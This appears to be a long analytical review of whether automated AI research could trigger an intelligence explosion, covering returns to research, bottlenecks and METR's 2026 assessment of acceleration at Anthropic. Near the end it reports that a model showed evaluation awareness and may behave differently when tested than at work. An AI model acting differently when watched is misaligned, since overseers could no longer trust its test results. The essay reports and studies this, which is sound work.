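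The length of the first doubling matters just as much. The 4.5-month figure is today's pace, with human researchers still in charge, so it leaves out any immediate jump when millions of AI researchers start work. If the first doubling took a month, as Eth and Davidson suppose for illustration, the nine doublings would take just under four months. Ho and Whitfill put recent software progress in language models at about threefold a year, which is slower than Chan and colleagues' figure. Starting from the slower pace, the nine doublings would take about 29 months.

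Such a jump could make progress very fast for a while even if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which they think is roughly comparable to recent yearly gains from software and hardware together. In a more extreme case, with an r of 0.9 and a first doubling of three days, the first year would bring about five years' worth of progress at the present rate, and the second only about a year and a half's worth. Those who count a single jump in speed as an intelligence explosion would call this one, although the acceleration would not sustain itself.

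### What past research suggests about r

Researchers can estimate r before AI can do all the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. If software has doubled more often than the effort has, r is above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* focused on software research because it is arguably the closest stand-in for the work of developing AI.

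Ho and Whitfill, writing for the same institute, studied computer vision (recognising what is in an image), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured research effort by counting the papers in each area in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work. They measured progress using estimates of how quickly the software in each area had become more efficient. They used Bayesian inference to find which values of λ and β fitted the data.

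Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.069 to 3.212, is entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two areas, 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708, both include values below 1. If the method is sound, progress is more likely than not to accelerate in each area, but there is a real possibility that it would fizzle out in two of the three.

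Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without counting papers. They used OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025, when its spending on compute rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because they guessed that it took up about two-thirds of the research budget. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year in the same period. These figures give an r of about 0.96, almost exactly on the borderline. An estimate based on one company over three years can't overturn the others, but it shows how much the answer depends on what counts as research effort.

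Eth and Davidson are more confident that r is above 1. They report earlier Epoch AI estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best allocation of resources) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles, though these areas are less relevant to modern AI. Their own best guess is about 1 to 4, which allows for improvements made after the main training run and for new abilities, since measures of training efficiency miss both. They suggest that each might as much as double r, but these adjustments are judgements with little data behind them.

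These publications also provide less evidence than the same number of independent studies would, because Eth and Davidson both co-wrote the September paper, which has 22 authors, and all three sets of calculations draw on Epoch AI's estimates.

### Why the estimates may be wrong

Research in one area often uses ideas from another. Many language models depend on residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, but a count of language-model papers leaves out the people who developed it. OpenAI's staff numbers likewise leave out the academics whose work the company used. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies' own, so including it would make total effort grow more slowly and raise the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge, however, that ideas from outside the leading companies may be much less useful, because nobody knows whether they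 will work on the largest models.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when improvements spread between organisations, the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single company is. A regulator who looked at one company at a time could miss this.

Other problems could make the estimates too high. The estimates use data from years in which companies were also buying far more chips, and some software improvements only help much when more computation is available. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs and much smaller ones in small runs. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have come from the extra chips. In a software-driven explosion the stock of chips would hardly grow, so r would be lower than the historical record suggests. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, on one standard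 assumption about how research combines labour and compute, every estimate of r should be cut to a third, which would put all of them below 1.

It is also unclear what A should measure. Existing estimates use the efficiency of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of running a model. The two may not improve at the same rate, although they nearly did in image recognition, where an OpenAI analysis that Eth and Davidson cite found that efficiency doubled every 16 months for training and every 15 months for running.

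A deeper problem is that most of these models treat better AI as simply more AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, the researcher behind OpenAI's early GPT models. Its own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI produces on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

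Accounting for capability could raise or lower r. If one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, an AI that gets smarter adds more to the workforce than the equations account for, which would raise r. But Ho and Whitfill point out that AI's intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than its efficiency. If A measured intelligence instead of efficiency, past research would seem to have achieved less, and the estimate of r would fall. Ord says that models based on efficiency really describe a "labour explosion". He treats them as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

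### Can millions of AI researchers work at once?

A value of r that is accurate for the past might not hold for a vastly larger workforce. The equation has worked for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but an automated workforce could grow many times over in a year. The equation also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time, so it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

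Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, asks what happens if there is a limit to how much R&D can be done in parallel. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. The factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes however many engineers join the team, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more engineers work in parallel.

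AI research faces the same problem. Many calculations in an experiment can't start until earlier ones finish. A million researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work, learn from one another's results and combine them. AI researchers might coordinate better than people do, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records in full. But they also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

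His model therefore depends on how quickly research improves the ability to work in parallel:

- If this ability grows at least as fast as the workforce, the usual result holds and an r above 1 leads to an explosion.
- If it grows faster than the technology itself but more slowly than the workforce, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it grows only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but progress does not keep accelerating.

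Past data can't show which of these applies, because until now a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion in Trammell's model, but an r above 1 would no longer guarantee one. He still thinks automating research will probably produce an explosion. He suggests that researchers could learn more by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. They could then see how many agents can work on it before they start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

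### Could progress become infinitely fast?

If the example with λ = 1.40 continued past the ninth doubling, the doublings would keep getting shorter and together take only about 19 months, at which point the equation gives infinite software quality. Mathematicians call this a singularity, because the curve becomes vertical at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, since the model would stop being accurate first. He also shows that the prediction depends on an unrealistic assumption.

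The equation treats progress as continuous, so that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice AI researchers have to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute. Ord calls the time it takes to go once round this loop the generation time. He proves that progress can become infinite by a fixed date only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period.
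- The improvements, added together, have no upper limit.

Suppose each generation takes three months and adds the square of the current level of ability. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million, all within 15 months. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability never becomes infinite, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. Suppose instead that each generation adds just 1 but takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, infinitely many generations fit into a year, and ability becomes infinite by the end of that year.

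Generation times also have to shrink quickly. If successive generations took a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time would still grow without limit, so ability could not become infinite by any fixed date.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, because training runs, experiments and chip manufacture all take some minimum time. An AI can redesign the tools and instructions around itself in seconds, but he expects these gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He therefore thinks the most likely kind of explosion would outpace exponential growth for a while without ever becoming vertical.

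In his scenario, human research at first drives steady exponential growth. As AI takes over the research, each generation takes less time and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Eventually AI approaches some upper limit on its abilities and progress slows.

This also means that measurements of r can't confirm an explosion. Returns above 1 over some period are evidence for one, but later returns might differ and generation times might stop falling. If a company's models improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and that pattern continued, growth would keep getting faster without ever becoming infinite, even though the company might seem to be heading for a singularity. Ord does not find this reassuring, because if AI made research ten times as fast and then stopped accelerating, each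 year would still bring a decade of progress.

### Feedback through hardware and the economy

The calculations so far cover only software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors of the economy at once, where progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive.

In their model, automation activates two kinds of feedback. One is technological. For example, improvements in software and hardware each speed up research on the other. The other is economic, because better technology raises output and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

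In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Ord's work suggests treating the six-year figure with caution, because hardware has some of the longest generation times. He notes that designing a successor to the machines that now print the most advanced chips could take decades.

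## What could prevent an explosion?

Even if returns to research effort are high enough for the loop to accelerate, a severe enough shortage of any other input to research could stop the acceleration. These inputs, which the equation for r leaves out, are chips for experiments, training data, people to do what AI can't yet do, and time.

### Too few chips for experiments

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. In a software-driven explosion, the workforce might grow a thousandfold while the stock of chips hardly grew. A larger team might save some compute by designing better experiments or discarding bad ideas before testing them. But if every promising idea still needed a large test, most of the new researchers would be waiting for chips.

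The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it for labour and compute in AI research. If it is above 1, an explosion depends on r, as before. If it is below 1, compute limits research effort however many researchers there are, and an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI.

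They estimated the elasticity from how companies responded to prices. If wages rise relative to the cost of compute, a company that can replace staff with compute will buy more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu collected wages, staff numbers, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 company-years of data. They fitted two models to it:

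| What the model counts as an input | Estimated elasticity | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.58 | Labour can easily replace compute |
| Experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs | −0.10 | Extra researchers are useless without extra experiments |

An elasticity can't be below zero in theory, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models give different results because the largest training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The same spending therefore looks like a switch from labor to cheaper compute in the raw-compute model, but like paying more for experiments that labor can't replace in the experiments model. Better algorithms would not remove the shortage in the experiments model, because they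 improve experiments and frontier training runs in the same proportion.

The data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the −0.10 estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The raw-compute estimate is also fragile. When they priced compute differently, it fell from above 1 to 0.89, though that is within the margin of error of 1.

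The usual reply is that small experiments can predict large ones. A company that can extrapolate from tests a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small scales, and that more research could plausibly improve their methods. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed thousandfold advantage makes no difference to whether an explosion happens. It raises the number of useful experiments once, and then the same limit applies. To keep overcoming that limit, AI researchers would have to keep learning from ever smaller tests.

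Companies have much of the evidence that could settle this. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask them to publish what they spend on experimental compute in each area of research, and how that spending has changed. Records of how often small tests correctly predicted large-scale results would also help. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity directly.

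### Improvements that need scale

Some software improvements are worth much more in large training runs than in small ones. One study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later tried to find out where that gain came from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

Researchers trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain each. Together, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, including the move to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM. The total was still under 100-fold after adding published estimates for innovations the researchers couldn't test.

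Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's efficiency advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch to early transformers improved efficiency 352-fold. A later correction to how developers balance a model's size against the amount of training data brought a further 3.7-fold gain. Smaller innovations raised the total to about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the correction, whose benefits both depend on scale, accounted for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically.

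If this is right, software would improve more slowly once training runs stopped growing. The reply about small experiments would also be weaker, because an idea that looks modest in a small test might be transformative in a large one. A company that screened its ideas with small tests could discard its best ones.

The result also casts doubt on the growth rates used to estimate r. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, a more efficient type of transformer. The series appears to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with the LSTM, but appears to make no progress when compared with an ordinary transformer, because it is always twice as efficient as that transformer.

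However, the largest model trained for the study had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the 2023 figures are extrapolated from a much smaller scale. The study also leaves out advances since 2023, including the reinforcement learning behind recent gains in coding. And an automated workforce would start with today's chips, which already allow very large tests. The finding is therefore some evidence that a software-driven explosion would be slower, but weaker evidence that one could not happen. Comparing newer methods at much larger scales would provide stronger evidence, but few organisations other than the frontier developers could afford it.

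### Running short of data

Language models learned most of what they know from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 people will add new text too slowly to sustain even today's pace of AI progress. Experts can also provide training data by demonstrating tasks, but they may struggle to demonstrate them at a level beyond their own.

Developers increasingly train models on problems with checkable answers. This works in mathematics and coding because a program can check each attempt in seconds. Much of AI research can be checked in a similar way, since an agent can change the training code, run it and see whether the model learns faster. In biology, checking an answer may take weeks of laboratory work, and the result may still be ambiguous.

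A data shortage might change the kind of acceleration that happens rather than prevent one. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that produce most economic value. In their model, the feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could keep getting better at making AI more efficient while improving slowly at medical or legal work because it lacked feedback there.

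The feedback loop of AI improving AI would slow down if good AI research also depended on abilities that are hard to check, such as judging which question to pursue. Researchers could test this by training a model only on problems with checkable answers, then asking experts to grade its open-ended research. If its research improved as much as its test scores, a lack of training data would be a much weaker limit.

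### The last tenth of the work

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The other ten days of work still need people, so the project runs ten times as fast. Making AI better at the tasks it already does would not speed up the project any further.

This is Amdahl's law again, which Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies to scientific progress. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor S, the work as a whole speeds up by

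1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

As S grows, this approaches its cap of 1/(1 − f). If f is 0.9 and AI does those tasks ten times as fast, rather than instantly, the overall speed-up is about 5.3.

| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Days left out of 100 | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 95% | 5 | 20 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1,000 times |

Raising the automated share of the original work from 90% to 95% halves what remains, which doubles the cap on the speed of progress. The cap keeps rising as long as AI keeps taking over part of the remaining work, so hard tasks hold progress at a fixed speed only if automation stops.

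In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli works out how fast the cap set by tasks that only people can do must rise for an explosion to happen. AI never automates everything in his model, but an explosion can still happen if two conditions hold. First, the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough, which raises the cap. Second, the computing power AI needs for each task must fall fast enough for AI to supply the labour that the higher cap allows. Automating more tasks is not sufficient, because it spreads the same chips over more work.

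His model allows a larger speedup than Amdahl's law, because plentiful work on automated tasks can partly make up for scarce human work on the rest. With the degree of substitution he assumes, automating 90% of tasks would raise total research effort about 370-fold if AI labour were unlimited, compared with tenfold under Amdahl's law. Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, also treats the strength of bottlenecks as a key quantity, alongside the share of tasks AI performs and its productivity at them.

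Tadepalli then estimates both conditions from recent trends. He infers the rate of automation from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Each condition requires a return above 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for automation and 1.07 for efficiency, but both ranges extend well below 1. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations.

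The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, which would lower the chance of an explosion, so that figure is not an overall probability. In the model, the most important thing to measure is the rate of efficiency gains. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten, so better figures from the companies would remove much of the uncertainty.

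Researchers have some idea which tasks AI will automate last. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can already produce any number of ideas.

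Uneven automation could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. Total compute use falls by about half, and further work on that process saves almost no compute. Similarly, code that already runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical maximum speed can only double in speed. Progress could accelerate while AI made improvements of this kind, then slow down when only the others were left.

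### Waiting for results

A frontier training run can take three months or more. Even if AI did everything else instantly, a company that trained each new model from scratch could produce only about four generations a year. Each generation might be a bigger advance than the last, but training on the next couldn't start until it was finished.

Chan and colleagues describe two ways to shorten the wait for a better model. A company can keep improving an existing model through post-training, or it can use more efficient training to reach a given level of ability sooner. If training became four times as efficient, a three-month run would take about three weeks. But a company that stopped after three weeks would give up the stronger model it could have trained in three months. Nobody has direct evidence of how far either method could go.

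More chips would let a company run more experiments at the same time, but each experiment would take just as long, so the delay would remain. The company also couldn't try every possibility at once. Trammell considers a model with ten trillion parameters, each of which can only be on or off. Such a model has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, far too many even to store. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results.

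Trammell's limit on parallel research applies to the researchers as well as the experiments. He expects the switch from people to AI to bring a large one-off improvement in coordination, but further improvements would take research. AI might partly escape the limit by becoming more intelligent rather than more numerous, because a researcher with better judgement needs fewer rounds of trial and error.

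### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

Salvaggio's objection is more conceptual. A system that improves itself needs a signal of whether each change was an improvement, and where no people are involved, that signal has to replace human judgement. A program can check whether code works, but it cannot reliably check whether a research question was worth asking. Salvaggio argues that today's models cannot produce equally good signals for every part of their own development, so it is unclear what "self" would be doing the improving.

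He compares a closed loop to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. Agents that are copies of one model tend to choose similar tasks, and without a source of variety their work may converge instead of improving. He cites an experiment in which agents failed at open-ended research partly because they did not abandon approaches that were not working.

His objection is strongest against the older idea of a single program that rewrites itself. In the version that AI researchers now discuss, a whole company improves itself, using signals that include training costs, customers' complaints and the opinions of its staff. The loop can run on those signals, but as long as it needs the staff, their time limits its speed. One optimistic company researcher made a similar point to Field and colleagues, saying that human time would no longer be a constraint once models could evaluate their own answers,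 which they had only recently begun to do.

Convergence may be easier to fix. Trammell agrees that copies of a model are now much less varied than a human team and calls this a severe limitation. But neural networks are far easier to alter than brains, so he expects developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

### Company researchers and academics

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Sixteen expressed doubt about explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven named compute as a possible limit and five named data. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

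Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics were more sceptical, and more often expected obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

Company researchers have better information about the latest systems, and one said that colleagues had seen past objections turn out false. But company researchers also have reasons to be overconfident. Companies need to impress investors, and academics who believe in rapid progress tend to leave for industry. Academia has the opposite bias, and one interviewee said that anyone who raised the subject there risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

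The interviews are a better guide to the arguments than to how common each view is. Field and colleagues did not choose people at random, and only 25 of the 182 they invited took part. The interviews also predate the models of 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds.

### Fast progress without an explosion

Even if these limits prevented an explosion, AI could still progress much faster than it does now. Software has recently improved roughly threefold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Together, these have increased effective compute roughly tenfold a year in recent years.

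If AI made software progress three times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, software would improve 27-fold a year and effective compute would grow about 90-fold. The next thousandfold increase in effective compute would then take about 18 months instead of three years. If only 90% of research were automated and software progress ran at the resulting cap of ten times the current pace, the same increase would take just under seven months. In both cases, progress would not accelerate after the initial jump. These estimates assume that companies keep buying chips at the present rate. If they stopped, effective compute would grow more slowly, and software would also improve more slowly if Gundlach and colleagues are right.

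The limits can also loosen. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual companies. This process is slower than improving software, because someone has to build the chips and data centres. But a lack of experiments might not hold a company back until research had been speeding up for a year, and by then it might be able to afford many more chips.

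## How much AI research does AI do now?

The best outside evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research covers only one company, Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined research there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, mostly because of AI's contribution.

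### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR test scores for released and unreleased models, staff surveys, figures on staffing and training compute, and records of how much more efficient its training methods had become. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The unreleased models mattered because, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, anyone who saw only the public models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with a model called Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

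METR's main published measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, this number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

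METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the contributions add up, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level. Cotra points out that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for giving AI such a large share.

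The size of the speed-up also depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 times, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and that it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also lists reasons to think that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If so, part of the apparent speed-up is Anthropic catching up after that slow period.

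Most of the tests have clear answers, so Anthropic's models might have improved twice as fast on them while improving much less at open-ended work. But METR says its estimate could also be too low, because the index has sometimes understated growth in what models can do in practice, and some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months. Overall, METR thinks the true speed-up could easily be 1.3 or 3 times, and its team did not fully agree.

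Anthropic redacted a report of about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose which conclusions depended on the missing material, but it could not restore any of it. The published part is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster on well-defined tasks, but nearly all the evidence that AI is responsible is private.

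METR also looked for limits that might stop an intelligence explosion and saw no sign that a shortage of new algorithms, training compute, experiments or data would block progress in the next 12 months. This is one of its weakest findings, because METR changed its view of these limits several times as more data came in, and because Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version.

### Are Anthropic's staff twelve times as productive?

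In informal Slack polls, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that employees put little effort into their answers, and that making an individual faster does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

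METR had earlier evidence that people misjudge how much time AI saves them. It ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster, as IBM recounts in *Does AI Really Make Coding Faster?*, an article in Japanese. The AI tools in that trial were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time they save.

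Even so, Cotra argues that something close to the staff's figure is what a doubling of progress would require. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. A model improves through better software and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before and overall progress doubles, software must improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Improving software takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of the software speed-up, which is four to nine times.
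3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so even more labour is needed to keep up the new pace. Her rough guess for the present is ten times.

She means an increase like every researcher doing ten days of work each day, which is worth more than hiring nine colleagues for each of them. Her second step matters most, because if labour could not replace experiments at all, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's models, no amount of extra labour would have doubled the pace. Her calculation therefore shows that a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company, but it does not confirm either number.

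### What the companies' own figures measure

The companies publish several other numbers about AI's part in their research. They measure quite different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Who wrote the code |
| Anthropic merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024 | How much code the company produces |
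| Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026 | How much of the work AI can mostly complete under supervision |
| OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in September 2026 | Whether AI can do well-defined tasks that take a researcher a few days |

AI can write most of a researcher's code while barely speeding up her work. Suppose she used to spend four hours of an eight-hour day writing code. Claude now writes 80% of it, but she spends three and a half hours giving it instructions, checking the results and writing the rest. This saves her half an hour, so her work goes about 7% faster.

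The amount of code is somewhat more informative. If coding makes up a third of a researcher's contribution, so that research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, then eight times as much code means twice as much research. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models and found a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone in all of them. He assumed that each line was as useful and concise as before, which may be false, since a model can easily write ten lines where a person would write three. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. Kwa also noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second human had.

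Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, meaning that work is rated AL4 on a scale from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person oversees it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the figure was below 1% in February, that AI at least collaborates on over 90% of the work, and that no measured area has reached AL5. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform.

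The change may have been more gradual than the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months makes it look. A task counts toward the figure only if Claude leads it, so a small improvement can move a task from not counting at all to counting in full. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

Even if Claude instantly did the 26% of the work that it leads and gave no other help, Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times. Most of the doubling in the pace of research would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them rather than by working on its own.

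OpenAI's "intern" also works under human direction, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. According to Help Net Security, a person had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Such agents are still useful to a researcher, who can get a day's work done by stepping in a few times. But this arrangement would not scale to millions of automated researchers, because there are far too few people to intervene.

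### Have the companies crossed their own thresholds?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each defined levels of automated research that call for extra caution. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra describes from the version of July 2026. It has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
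- This is plausibly the result of AI automating the work, rather than of faster growth in compute or other inputs.

For most of the year, Anthropic maintained that it had not reached this point. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and did not account for the possibility that research might accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

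In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before because its models were nearing the maximum score on its most concrete tests, which could no longer register further gains. METR later reviewed the report along with a private version. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

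In September, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling, although Zvi notes that it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. In a stock-market filing published the same week as METR's assessment, Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just below the required doubling, and its uncertainty interval extends well above two. The policy also counts a doubling that the company expects but hasn't yet observed, which makes the threshold easier to meet. But METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy requires twice the fastest earlier rate. If Anthropic progressed faster during some period before AI contributed much, the same recent progress would amount to less than a doubling.

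Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, promised a report within weeks on where the company stands in relation to its policy. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and noted METR's view that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

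OpenAI's threshold is based on what a model can do rather than how fast the company is moving. In its system card, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. It is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released outside the company. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework defined "High" as equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. The next level, "Critical", required either a superhuman AI research scientist or a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

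A model can therefore be rated "High" while people still direct the research and the company speeds up only a little. The rating is also uncertain because the new Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, according to the card, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in tests than at work.

### Longer tasks, in tests and at work

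METR's time horizon is the most widely used public measure of AI's progress towards doing research. It is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR timed skilled people on tasks that took them from a second to many hours, then gave the same tasks to AI models. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, explains that models quickly reach the top score on any single test, while human time gives one scale for tasks of very different difficulty.

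The horizon has grown from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. It used to grow about threefold a year and now grows about tenfold, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The measure therefore became much less useful around the time Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up.

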